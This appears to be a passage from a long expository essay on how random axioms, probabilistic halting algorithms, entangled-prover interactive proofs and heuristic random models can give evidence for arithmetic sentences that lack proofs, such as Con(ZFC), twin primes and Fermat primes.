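So the tosses will almost certainly give us some sentence that PA does not prove, but if we name an unprovable sentence beforehand, they will almost certainly not prove it.

The same counting shows that random axioms are almost useless not only for proving Con(PA) but also as evidence for it, at least to a learner with coherent probabilities. Let R be the sentence that x has complexity at least 980. Conditioning on R changes the probability of any other sentence by at most P(not R). PA proves that fewer than one string in 2^20 has complexity below 980, so the average of P(not R) over all 1,000-bit strings is below one in a million. Because the learner already expects almost every such axiom to be true, a random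 one changes the learner's probability for Con(PA) by less than one in a million on average.

### Shorter proofs of what PA already proves

The counting argument turns a proof with random axioms into an ordinary proof, but the ordinary proof can be enormous. In the example with 1,000 tosses, it has to combine separate arguments for 2^980 strings.

Random axioms can save a lot of work. Suppose we want to show that two complicated expressions define the same polynomial in arithmetic modulo a prime. Two different polynomials of degree at most 100 agree at no more than 100 points. If the prime is about 10^12, we can pick a number r at random and add the axiom "if the two expressions agree at r, they agree everywhere". This axiom is false with probability at most 10^(−10). We then only have to calculate both expressions at r.

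Bienvenu and colleagues use a chain of such steps to prove sentences about finitely many true-or-false variables, each introduced by "for every" or "there is". Checking such a sentence directly can take exponential time. They conclude that if ordinary proofs were never more than polynomially longer than proofs with random axioms, NP would equal PSPACE. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a machine can check quickly, and PSPACE contains those a machine can solve with a modest amount of memory. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

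Random sampling can therefore make us confident of a sentence that a known calculation would settle, long before we could finish that calculation.

### One well-chosen string

Random axioms are weak, but not because of the kind of sentence they are. *Are random axioms useful?* (2011) shows that adding the exact complexity of every string to arithmetic is equivalent to adding every true Π1 sentence. Bienvenu and colleagues show that the complexity of one well-chosen string of each length is enough.

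Let r be the first n-bit string in dictionary order with complexity at least n, and suppose we add the axiom that r has complexity at least n. Every earlier n-bit string has a program shorter than n bits, so we can run all the programs shorter than n bits until they have output all of those strings. Let B be the number of steps this takes.

Any halting program that is shorter than n bits by some fixed margin must stop within B steps. If one ran for longer, we could use it to calculate its running time, run all programs shorter than n bits for that long, and pick out r as the first n-bit string that none of them had printed. This would describe r in fewer than n bits, contradicting the axiom.

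With the axiom, PA can prove that a short enough program never halts. It only has to verify that the program is still running after B steps. For large enough n, one such program searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1, so the axiom implies Con(PA).

The chance of tossing r is 2^(−n), and no algorithm can find r for every n. Bienvenu and colleagues show that, for any sentence PA does not prove, we could add true complexity axioms for all but one in 2^20 of the strings of every length and still not prove it, if we chose the strings to avoid doing so. If we weaken the bound from "at least n" to "at least n − c log n" for a suitable constant c, the axioms about the strings r no longer prove every true Π1 sentence.

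### What a machine with coins can print

The difference between a target fixed in advance and a random outcome already appears in a 1956 theorem by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro. They proved that if a machine that flips coins has a positive probability of printing a particular infinite sequence, then a machine that doesn't flip coins can print it too.

If a machine that tosses coins has a positive probability of printing a particular infinite sequence, a machine without coins can print it too. Suppose the probability is one in a thousand. Some finite series of opening tosses raises it above 1/2. A machine without coins can store those tosses, simulate all the ways the later ones could fall, and print each digit once more than half of the simulations agree on the sequence up to that point. No algorithm can print the sequence of correct verdicts on all Π1 sentences,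 so a machine with coins has probability 0 of getting every verdict right. If it simply prints its own tosses, it will almost certainly print an uncomputable sequence, but not one that anybody could have specified beforehand.

Completions of PA fall between these cases. There are many of them, so a machine with coins could print a different one each time, and the 1956 theorem does not directly rule this out. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that the probability of printing a completion is still 0. Levin's *Forbidden Information* shows how to derive this from the older theorem. If a completion is computable from an algorithmically random sequence, then so is the halting problem. The solution to the halting problem is a particular uncomputable sequence, so by the 1956 theorem a machine with coins has probability 0 of printing it.

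Levin contrasts PA with an artificial theory that has no computable completion but that coin tosses complete with probability 99%. The theory assigns truth values to a sequence of basic sentences. Its axioms rule out every finite string of truth values that can be printed by a program at least 7 bits shorter than the string, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. Every computable sequence eventually breaks these axioms, because a short program can print a long initial stretch of it. A sequence of coin tosses breaks them with probability below 1/128. Coin tosses work here because almost any choice of truth values completes the theory, whereas almost none completes PA.

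The strongest form of the negative result involves Chaitin's number Omega, the probability that a universal machine halts when it reads coin tosses as its program. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2018) surveys its properties. The first n bits of Omega determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To find out which do, we run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that have halted, until the total reaches the number given by those n bits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running then will never halt, because halting would push the total past Omega.

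Any consistent formal system of the usual kind can determine only finitely many bits of Omega, and Robert Solovay constructed a version of Omega for which ZFC cannot determine even one. If we fix beforehand a sentence saying that a particular distant bit is 1, we can guess whether it is true by tossing a coin and be right half the time, but random axioms will almost certainly not settle it unless PA already does.

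Two sequences share information if knowing one shortens the description of the other. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) explains Levin's theorem that every completion of PA shares an infinite amount of information with Omega. Levin also proposed an Independence Postulate, which says roughly that nothing in the physical world shares infinite information with a mathematically definable sequence. (The digits of pi are consistent with this because a short program contains all their information.) The postulate is a strong claim about physics, since it already implies that no device will ever print Omega. If it is true, Levin's theorem implies that no physical process can produce a completion of PA either, even one that can't be defined.

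### A program that is still running

A random sample might still give us evidence about a given Π1 sentence if we treat the sentence as one of many similar cases. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is true if a program that checks the even numbers in turn, and stops at a counterexample, never halts. If this program has been running for a long time, we could look at other programs that have run for as long and ask what fraction of them ever halt.

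Calude and Stay illustrate this in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* with a toy machine that has eight three-bit programs. Six of them eventually halt, two at the first step and four after the fifth. Six programs are therefore still running after five steps, and one picked from them at random will halt with probability 4/6. By step 16 every program that will ever halt has done so, and the probability that either of the remaining two will halt is 0.

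This is the probability we want, but calculating it requires knowing which programs eventually halt. Calude and Stay therefore choose the program at random and also assume a computable probability distribution over times. For any k, they can then calculate a time T after which the probability of halting is below 2^(−k).

The bound is small because the postulated distribution gives little probability to times later than T, whatever the program does. For one of the postulated distributions and k = 20, a cut-off of 22 steps can be enough, depending on the machine. Many programs halt after their 22nd step, so the bound does not justify concluding that a program still running then has less than one chance in a million of halting.

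They defend the postulate by showing that late halting times are unusual numbers. If an N-bit program halts after t steps, then "run this program and count the steps" describes t in only slightly more than N bits. Most numbers far larger than 2^N have no description that short, so possible halting times are very sparse among them.

But sparse halting times do not make halting unlikely. There are only 2^N programs of N bits, so they have at most 2^N halting times, which must be sparse among the numbers up to some huge T. For example, a program that counts to 10^100 and then stops has only one halting time, but it is certain to halt.

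Calude and Stay themselves point out further problems. We could design a universal machine on which a one-bit program tests the Riemann hypothesis, and the cut-off for that program would then be absurdly early. They therefore ask for an "honest" machine, which counts a fair number of steps for each operation. On one natural machine, the program for Goldbach's conjecture has 3,484 bits, so their cut-off for ruling out algorithmically random halting times would be more than 10^2,000 steps. *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) shows that this cut-off cannot be improved much in general.

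### Estimating the cut-off from a sample

In *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem* (2018), Cristian Calude and Monica Dumitrescu bound a different error, that of declaring that a halting program never halts. They define a computable distribution over the running times of halting programs, and run a program until the time by which a halting program would have stopped with probability 1 − ε. If it is still running, they declare that it never halts. For a halting program whose running time follows the distribution, this procedure gives the wrong verdict with probability at most ε.

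The choice of distribution is somewhat arbitrary, so Calude and Dumitrescu, in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, estimate the cut-off from a random sample of halting programs instead. Suppose we want to be 99% confident that at most 1% of halting programs run past it. With a margin of half a percentage point, their formula asks for 92,104 programs. We sort their running times and use the 91,644th smallest as the cut-off. (The inequality they cite is for a time fixed beforehand, whereas this cut-off depends on the sample. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers all times at once, gives the same numbers.)

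Both guarantees concern programs that halt. Someone whose program is still running wants to know the chance that it will never halt, which also depends on how many programs ever halt.

| Out of a million programs | If 50% halt | If 99.9% halt |
|---|---|---|
| Halt after the cut-off | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Never halt | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those still running that will halt | 1% | 91% |

In both columns, 1% of the halting programs run past the cut-off. But the verdict "never halts" is almost always right in the first column and usually wrong in the second.

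Getting a fair sample of halting programs is also hard, because we can't tell which programs never halt and should be discarded. If we discard every program that takes too long, we lose those that halt late and set the cut-off too early. No algorithm can sample uniformly from the halting programs of whatever length we choose, because otherwise we could solve the halting problem by simulating the algorithm on all possible coin tosses and listing the programs it might return.

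Sampling can still give us real data. We could run a million random programs for a billion steps, keep those still running, and count how many stop within the next billion. But these would be random strings of code, and we probably couldn't learn much from them about a program that a mathematician wrote to look for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture.

### Why the error rate cannot go to zero

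For some machines, an algorithm can decide the halting problem correctly for nearly all programs without using cut-offs. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2005) gives such an algorithm for a standard type of Turing machine whose tape is infinite in only one direction. The share of programs it decides approaches 100% as programs get longer, because most random programs soon run off the end of the tape.

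Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, study the halting problem for optimal machines, which run programs in an optimal language. They show that for any algorithm that tries to decide which programs halt, the fraction of wrong or missing answers on programs of up to n bits stays above some positive number once n is large.

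Let H be the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. If we know H and n, we can run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until H of them have halted, then list every string they printed. The first string missing from the list has complexity above n. So H cannot have a description much shorter than n bits, since that description would also give us a short description of the missing string.

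Suppose an algorithm is right about all but a fraction 2^(−d) of these programs. Counting its "yes" answers gives H to within about 2^(n−d), and a correction of about n − d bits gives H exactly. Describing d takes roughly 2 log₂ d more bits, and describing the algorithm takes a fixed number. If d were large, the full description of H would be much shorter than n bits. So d has a limit, which depends on the algorithm, and the error rate can't fall below the corresponding fraction.

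A longer algorithm can have a lower limit. For any positive error rate, some algorithm achieves that rate or a lower one at infinitely many lengths. But there is also a fixed positive error rate that every algorithm returns to, or very nearly returns to, at infinitely many lengths.

The same reasoning shows that we cannot calculate the proportion of halting programs, which the table needed. For an optimal machine, this proportion does not approach a limit as programs get longer. Any computable sequence of estimates is wrong by more than some fixed amount at every program length beyond some point.

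Waiting longer reduces the number of halting programs still running, but very slowly. Their share of all programs of up to n bits falls to 2^(−k) only after about as long as the slowest halting program of roughly k bits takes to halt. This time grows faster than any computable function of k.

Tossing coins does not lower the error rate at a given length. Averaged over both the tosses and the programs, a randomised algorithm's error rate also stays above some positive number. But Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen find that a randomised algorithm can, with positive probability, produce a list of answers whose error rate comes as close to 0 as we like at infinitely many lengths, which no ordinary algorithm can do. These lengths depend on the tosses, so nobody can predict them.

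Even on a machine where the error rate goes to 0, that guarantees nothing about Goldbach's conjecture. The program that searches for a counterexample is one of at least 2^3,484 programs. An algorithm could give the wrong answer for it and the right answer for every other program, and its error rate would still go to 0.

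## Questioning provers more powerful than any algorithm

Suppose someone gives us a box and claims it solves the halting problem. We enter a program, and the box displays "halts" or "never halts". If the claim were true, we could find out whether ZFC is consistent by entering a program that searches ZFC's proofs for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. Unlike coin tosses, the box would settle a sentence we chose beforehand. But we would have to check its answers by computation.

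### Testing the box

If the box displays "halts", we can run the program until it stops. We can also find out how long that will take by asking about modified programs that stop if the original stops within t steps and otherwise loop forever. If the original stops after a billion steps and we keep doubling t, starting from 1, a correct box first displays "halts" after about 30 doublings. "Never halts" is harder to check, because running the program can only prove that answer wrong.

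A long record of correct answers doesn't help much. Suppose a fake box runs each program for 10^100 steps, looks for a ZFC proof of up to 10^100 symbols that settles whether the program halts, and displays "never halts" if it finds nothing. If ZFC proves only truths about halting, we could never catch the box in an error, because we would need a longer run or a longer proof than it had tried. Yet its answer about the consistency of ZFC would only mean that it had not found a contradiction, so trusting it would amount to following the rule "believe until a counterexample appears" with a faster computer.

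Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, raised the same question about testing such a box and considered a more modest fake. If every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, and the builders knew how, their box could find any solution we can check quickly and look far more powerful than it is.

### Random questions

We might learn more by asking questions that the box cannot predict. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time sends random questions to a prover with unlimited computing power, and accepts or rejects the prover's claim based on the answers.

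Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP∗ = RE*, give an example with two graphs, which are networks of dots and lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the dots turns one graph into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph it was. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If the claim is false, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which graph was picked, so any answer is right with probability 1/2. Repeating the test with fresh coin tosses gives statistically sound evidence even if the prover wants to deceive us.

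A single prover can establish exactly the claims in PSPACE this way. Two provers who cannot communicate can probably establish many more, because the verifier can check their answers against each other. But an algorithm could settle all these claims without any provers. The messages have limited length, so the provers have only finitely many strategies, and a slow algorithm could try them all and calculate the best chance of acceptance. If such a test could separate the programs that halt from those that don't, this calculation would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So even if we had a genuine halting box, we could not verify all its "never halts" answers this way.

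### Provers who share entanglement

Separated provers can coordinate their answers better if they share entangled particles. Measuring these particles can give correlated results that no plan agreed in advance could reproduce, although the provers cannot use them to send messages. For example, suppose the verifier sends each prover a random bit, and the provers win if their one-bit answers differ exactly when both received a 1. Entanglement raises their best chance of winning from 75% to about 85%. Since there is no limit on how much entanglement the provers might share, an algorithm can no longer try every strategy.

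In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that MIP∗ = RE. MIP∗ is the class of problems for which entangled provers can convince a fast verifier of every "yes" answer, and RE is the class of computably enumerable problems, such as the halting problem. Their proof turns any program into a game in which the verifier asks each of two provers one question. The provers have a strategy that always wins if the program halts, but no strategy wins more than half the time if it never halts.

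*The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021), a survey of a related question in mathematics, says such provers can convince a verifier of "whether or not" a program halts. This overstates the theorem, which only lets them establish that a program does halt. If they keep losing, the program may never halt, or they may be playing badly.

PA already proves every true claim that a program halts, so what the provers add is speed: the verifier's work depends on the program's length and not on how long it runs. But Ji and colleagues construct games of this kind in which the provers need a number of entangled quantum bits at least proportional to the program's running time to win more than half the time. For a program that runs for 10^100 steps, that would probably be more quantum bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

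### Claims that a program never halts

In *MIPco = coRE*, Lin (2025) proves the corresponding theorem for claims that a program never halts. The first "co" in the title stands for "commuting" and the second for "complement". The provers again have unlimited computing power, cannot communicate and answer one question each, but Lin allows them a more general kind of entanglement. Each prover in the 2020 theorem measures a separate part of a shared quantum system. Lin uses the commuting-operator model, in which both provers may measure the same system, which can be infinite, as long as the order in which they measure makes no difference.

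Some strategy wins with probability 1 if the program never halts, but no strategy wins with probability above 1/2 if it halts. This also holds for the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, so ideal provers could give us statistically sound evidence for Con(ZFC), which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent.

The proof uses two tools. One is an algorithm that calculates upper bounds that approach the provers' best chance of winning a game. The other is a compression procedure, which turns a list of games into a second list whose games require much less work from the verifier. If the provers can always win a game on the first list, they can always win the corresponding game on the second. If they can win at most half the time, the same limit holds for the corresponding game.

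A simplified version of Lin's construction is a list of games that refers to itself. In game n, the verifier first runs the program for n steps. If the program halts, the verifier plays a fixed game that no provers can win more than a third of the time. Otherwise, the verifier spends n steps calculating upper bounds on how often the provers can win game 1. If a bound shows that they cannot always win, they win game n automatically. If not, they play the compressed version of game n + 1.

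Suppose the program never halts but the provers cannot always win game 1. The upper bounds eventually show this, say in game 500, so the provers win game 500 automatically. Game 499 is the compressed version of game 500, so they can always win that too, and so on down to game 1, which contradicts the assumption. The provers can therefore always win game 1. If the program instead halts at step 500, they mostly lose game 500, and by the same chain they can win game 1 at most half the time.

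Ji and colleagues had called the result plausible in 2020 but left it open. *Tracially embeddable strategies* (2023), an earlier paper by Lin, showed how to approximate the infinite strategies by better-behaved ones, but left its main goal as a conjecture. Lin's proof won the Best Student Paper award at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, according to CWI's *Best Student Paper Award for Breakthrough in Quantum Complexity*. Lin's doctoral thesis (2026) also presents the proof. The revised version of the 2020 paper cites Lin's proof as settling the question. It also reports a machine-checked proof in the language Lean, but only of the earlier theorem, MIP∗ = RE.

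The verifier needs 20 rounds to get the error below one in a million. The chance that a false claim passes every round is at most 1/524,288 for 19 rounds and at most 1/1,048,576 for 20. The rounds should come one after another, with fresh random questions, so that the bound of 1/2 applies to each round whatever happened before and the bounds multiply. If the verifier asked all 20 pairs of questions at once, the provers could coordinate their answers across rounds. Lin proves that the error still shrinks exponentially for games modified in a particular way, but no such result is known for games in general.

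### Could real provers win?

Lin's bound of 1/2 also holds for provers with only finite entanglement, because the commuting-operator model includes everything they can do. But such provers may be unable to win even when the claim is true.

If two provers with finite entanglement could win the game for Con(ZFC) more than half the time, a calculation could verify this for their strategy or a close approximation to it. ZFC proves Lin's theorem, so it would also prove that the search for a contradiction never halts. Gödel's second theorem makes this impossible if ZFC is consistent. Therefore, no finite amount of entanglement lets the provers win this game more than half the time. They could do better only on claims that ZFC already proves, where the gain is again speed.

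So winning the game for Con(ZFC) requires infinite entanglement that no finite amount can approximate. Aaronson's *MIP∗=RE* lists the existence of such correlations among the consequences of the 2020 theorem, but the theorem shows only that they exist mathematically, and nobody knows whether they exist in nature. It is not absurd to think they do, since one standard axiomatic treatment of quantum physics uses commuting operators. *Logical possibilities for physics after MIP∗=RE* distinguishes four kinds of universe consistent with the theorem.

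An experiment could in principle help. Ji and colleagues describe a game that provers can always win in the commuting-operator model but can win at most half the time with finite entanglement. *MIP∗=RE and hypercomputation* (Taranovsky, 2020) suggests that the theorem might make it possible to test some claims of possessing infinitely many quantum bits. But Lin estimates that the known game has around 10^20 possible questions and answers, which is impractical, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general which games separate the two models. Even a successful experiment would not show how to win the game for Con(ZFC), because Lin's argument proves by contradiction that a winning strategy exists and doesn't describe one.

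### Provers who can do too much

The opposite worry is that the provers can do more than the model allows. We could keep them far apart and demand their answers before light could travel between them. If they managed to communicate anyway, they could choose each pair of answers together. If ZFC is consistent, every pair of questions in the game for Con(ZFC) must have an acceptable pair of answers, since otherwise no provers could always win. We could in principle check this finite fact, and it is all that communicating provers need to win every round, so their success would not be evidence about ZFC.

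Preventing communication is not enough either, because provers could conceivably share correlations that are stronger than quantum theory allows but still don't let them send messages. An algorithm can calculate how well such provers could do in any given game. They can do whatever Lin's provers can, so they can always win the games for programs that never halt. If they never had a perfect strategy for a program that halts, the calculation would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So for some halting programs, they could win every round and convince the verifier that the program never halts. The bound of 1/2 therefore depends on quantum theory being right about what separated provers can do.

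Suppose two boxes won 20 rounds of the game for Con(ZFC), and we had given probability 0.001 to their being ideal commuting-operator provers and had otherwise expected ordinary ones. The win would multiply our odds on Con(ZFC) by about 1,000. But if we had also given probability 0.01 to the boxes secretly communicating, the probability of winning would have been about 0.011 if ZFC is consistent and 0.010 if it isn't. The win would then raise our odds by only about a tenth, because we would conclude that the boxes were probably communicating. More rounds would not help, since communicating boxes would win those too.

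### Two players and a judge

The games so far are about Π1 and Σ1 sentences. Lin cites a result that also turns each Π2 sentence into a game. For example, the twin prime conjecture is a Π2 sentence, and it is true exactly when provers with finite entanglement can win its game with probability as close to 1 as they like. If it is false, their best chance of winning might still be 0.999999 or higher. Without a known gap between that chance and 1, no fixed number of rounds bounds the error.

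The logician Jaakko Hintikka developed an older kind of game in which two players choose values for the quantifiers of an arithmetical sentence. A challenger chooses a number for each "for every" and a defender chooses one for each "there is", working from left to right. A judge then checks the remaining calculation. The sentence is true exactly when the defender has a strategy that wins against every challenger, so this game works for all sentences of arithmetic.

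For the twin prime conjecture, the challenger names a number and the defender has to name a larger pair of twin primes. If the conjecture is false, an ideal challenger names a number beyond the last pair and always wins. A real challenger doesn't know where the last pair is. If he names 10^100 and the defender finds a larger pair, we have learned only that there is a pair above 10^100. If the defender gives up, there may still be a larger pair that he couldn't find.

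A defender can lose on a sentence with more quantifiers even when the sentence is easy to prove. PA proves that for every program there is a number m such that, if the program is still running after m steps, it never halts. The challenger names a program, the defender names m, and the challenger tries to name a later step at which the program stops. No algorithm can find such an m for every program, so every defender who follows an algorithm loses some plays to an ideal challenger.

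One play between fallible players is thus weak evidence in either direction. Suppose we think the defender would win 90% of the time if the sentence is true and 80% if it is false. A win then raises a probability of 50% to only about 53%. Repeating the game may add little, because a challenger who overlooked the winning number once is likely to overlook it again. In an interactive proof, the verifier's random questions limit how often a false claim is accepted, however clever the provers are. In this game, how often a false claim is accepted depends on the challenger's skill, and we have no comparable bound on how often he will miss a winning move.

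## Heuristic estimates for statements without proofs

Most number theorists are confident that there are infinitely many twin primes, although nobody has a proof. Their confidence comes largely from treating the primes as if they were drawn at random. Estimates made this way are easy to compute and often good, but they are not sound in any sense used so far. Some are badly wrong. They are not statistically sound either, because the calculation itself is deterministic, so repeating it gives the same answer.

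### The primes as a random set

Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. In 1936, Harald Cramér suggested studying a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x, and guessing that the primes share whatever properties such a set almost certainly has. In this model, x and x + 2 both belong to the set with probability 1/(ln x)². The set therefore contains about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, and infinitely many in total with probability 1.

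The same calculation gives infinitely many pairs x and x + 1, which is false, since one of the two is always even. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use this example to separate two kinds of doubt. The model's probabilities account for the chance that a random set contains few pairs, but not for the chance that the calculation missed a connection between the two events. For twin primes, the known connections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. The largest is that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime.

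### Is there another Fermat prime?

The Fermat numbers are F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five, F₀ to F₄, are prime, and nobody has found another prime among them. *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!* (Boklan and Conway, 2016) reports that F₅ to F₃₂ are all composite, as are F₃₆ to F₃₉, F₄₂, F₄₃ and many larger ones. In 2016, nobody knew whether F₃₃, F₃₄, F₃₅, F₄₀ or F₄₁ were prime. F₃₃ has about 2.6 billion digits. Nobody has even proved that infinitely many Fermat numbers are composite, and *Mathematical methods in solutions of the problems* (2017) lists this as an unsolved problem.

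If the Fermat number F_n is prime with probability 1/ln F_n, which is about 1/(2^n ln 2), then F₃₃ has about a 1 in 6 billion chance of being prime. The probability halves with each later number, so the expected number of primes from F₃₃ on is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Excluding the numbers known to be composite barely changes this.

However, Fermat numbers are not typical, because every prime factor of F_n leaves remainder 1 on division by 2^(n+2). F₃₃ therefore has no factor below 2^35. A number with no factor below B is about 1.78 × ln B times as likely to be prime as a random number of its size, which multiplies the chance for F₃₃ by 43. Above 2^35, the rule excludes all but about one prime in 2^34, but each remaining prime is much more likely than usual to be a factor. Harvey Dubner and Wilfrid Keller observed that a prime of the form k × 2^m + 1, with k odd, seems to divide some Fermat number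 with probability 1/k. For 641 = 5 × 2^7 + 1, this probability is 1/5, compared with a 1/641 chance of dividing a random number. If these two effects cancel, as Boklan and Conway think they nearly do, only the multiplier of 43 and its counterparts for larger n remain. The expected number of new Fermat primes is then about 15 in a billion.

Boklan and Conway's own bound is lower, at most 4/2^n for each F_n and one billionth in total, but their derivation looks wrong. They count the primes near F_n that leave remainder 1 on division by 2^(2n), and divide by the count of nearby numbers whose prime factors all have the restricted form. The second count should also include only numbers with this remainder, because F_n has it. With that correction, the ratio would probably exceed one half, since by their own estimate more than half of the numbers with such restricted factors are prime. Most Fermat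 numbers would then be prime, which the 28 composites from F₅ to F₃₂ rule out. The factors of F_n have their special form for an algebraic reason, so F_n does not resemble a random number that happens to have only such factors.

Nobody should be as confident as these figures suggest. If we give a 1% chance to some undiscovered structure that would make a new Fermat prime 10% likely, that alone contributes a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is more than 60,000 times the estimate of 15 in a billion.

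### Heuristics that failed

The same method gives probabilities for Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Christiano and colleagues treat "is a sum of two nth powers" and "is an nth power" as independent. Before any checking, they get a 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all larger n together. For n = 4, checking a = 6 lowers the estimate to 2.3%, and noticing that multiples of a solution are also solutions lowers it to 1.4%. Two facts about how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 2.2%.

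For n = 3, the method predicts infinitely many solutions with probability 1, but there are none. A search would not have exposed the mistake quickly, because the expected number of solutions with a and b up to a million is only about three, and the probability of finding none is about 5%. The events are far from independent, because a formula turns each solution into a larger one and every large solution arises this way from a smaller one. So without small solutions, there can be no large ones. However, the method correctly predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many solutions. Leonhard Euler had denied this, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988.

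Cramér's model also fails for primes in short intervals. It predicts about (ln x)² primes between x and x + (ln x)³, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as x grows. In 1985, Helmut Maier proved that the true count is infinitely often above this prediction, and infinitely often below it, by more than some fixed percentage. The same happens for any higher power of ln x. Maier chose intervals near multiples of the product of many small primes, where the share of numbers not divisible by any of those primes is unusually large or small.

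Such intervals are rare. Atle Selberg had shown, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the prediction is right for almost all x. Boklan and Conway rely on the principle that what holds for almost all cases very probably holds for a particular one, unless there is a good reason for it not to. They call this the "Uniformity Conceit". Maier's intervals are consistent with it because there is a reason for them, though nobody noticed that reason until about forty years after Selberg's result.

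Andrew Granville later corrected the model by removing the multiples of small primes before drawing at random from the remaining numbers. This correction is sensible, but it needs a rule about which facts about the primes the model may include. Christiano and colleagues point out that we could reach any conclusion we liked if we could impose any proven property of the primes on the random set.

### Conway's unsettleable problems

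If a sentence is true only because nothing happens to make it false, it may have no proof. Conway (2013) argues in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* that some very simple sentences are like this. He begins with a case where he can prove this. In a fraction game, we start with a whole number, multiply it by the first fraction on a fixed list that gives a whole number, and repeat. Conway gives a list of 24 fractions with which the game can imitate any program. For a suitable starting number, the game searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from a chosen system of axioms and reaches 1 if and only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the game never reaches 1, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove this.

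Conway's main example is a simpler rule, which sends 2k to 3k, 4k + 1 to 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 to 3k − 1. From 4 we get 6, 9, 7, 5 and then 4 again. From 8 we get 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, and the numbers keep growing, with some dips. The rule is a permutation, so every number has exactly one predecessor, and the numbers also grow going backwards from 8. He reports that they pass 10^400 in both directions. He calls it "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious", that the sequence never returns to 8.

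We can estimate the chance that it does. Suppose even and odd numbers are equally likely, so that each step multiplies the number by about 3/2 or 3/4. Each step then multiplies its reciprocal by about 2/3 or 4/3, which average 1, so the expected value of the reciprocal stays the same. The number therefore has at most one chance in R of ever falling to 1/R of its current size, because otherwise the reciprocal would grow on average. From 10^400, the chance of returning to 8 is less than one in 10^399.

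Conway admits that one observation casts some doubt on this kind of argument. In the cycle containing 82, the numbers fall by a factor of about 76,000 over 227 steps, although he expected them to grow by a factor of almost 2^19. But the bound above allows a fall this large from about one starting point in 76,000, and the same bound holds going backwards. He plotted six cycles for 20,000 steps in each direction, or 240,000 starting points, so one such fall is not very surprising.

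The evidence that the sentence about 8 is unprovable is much weaker than the evidence that it is true. Conway has no proof that it is unprovable and thinks none is possible. "8 never comes back" is a Π1 sentence, so a proof that the axioms cannot settle it would also show that it is true. He argues that there is no reason for the cycle to be infinite, and that the forward and backward paths have a tiny chance of meeting at some enormous number, which he doesn't expect any proof to rule out. But the random model also left a 0.14% chance of a solution to a⁵ + b⁵ = c⁵, and mathematicians proved in the 1820s that there is none. A small chance of failure in the model shows only that a proof would have to use some structure that the model leaves out. The permutation may have no such structure, but Conway hasn't shown this.

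Christiano and colleagues share his suspicion. If f is a complicated function with values 0 and 1 and no apparent pattern, the sentence "for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1" is almost certainly true, but a proof would have to exploit some special structure in f. They think unprovability is normal for such sentences, and that mathematicians rarely encounter it because they prefer subjects where they can prove things.

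### An estimator that listens to arguments

Christiano and colleagues want to make this reasoning as precise as proof. A proof checker takes a sentence and a proposed proof, and outputs whether the proof is valid. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a mathematical quantity and any set of arguments, and output a best guess that further arguments can change. For the probability of a sentence, the quantity is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise. They want the estimator to have six properties.

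- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

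They know of no estimator with all six properties, though they have not shown that the six are inconsistent. Their best attempt, "cumulant propagation", follows a calculation step by step, tracks the correlations identified in the arguments, and treats the others as zero. It lacks only the third property. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and we know from the arguments that the covariance is 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. The method takes the covariance of X and Z to be 0, and so estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square is never negative. Raising the answer to 0 would violate the second property, because the estimates of the separate terms still add up to −1.2. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For more complicated correlations, they know of no efficient way to make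 such guesses.

It is also impossible to guarantee that every valid argument improves the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and we know nothing else, so we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the estimate has become worse. Someone who chooses which arguments to supply can exploit this, much as a troll does with theorems. Christiano and colleagues reply that a good heuristic argument should withstand such treatment. For example, once the estimator has the usual argument about twin primes, no misleading selection of further arguments should move its estimate far. But nobody has built the estimator that would have to meet this requirement, and Christiano and colleagues expect the estimates for some self-referring sentences to oscillate forever.

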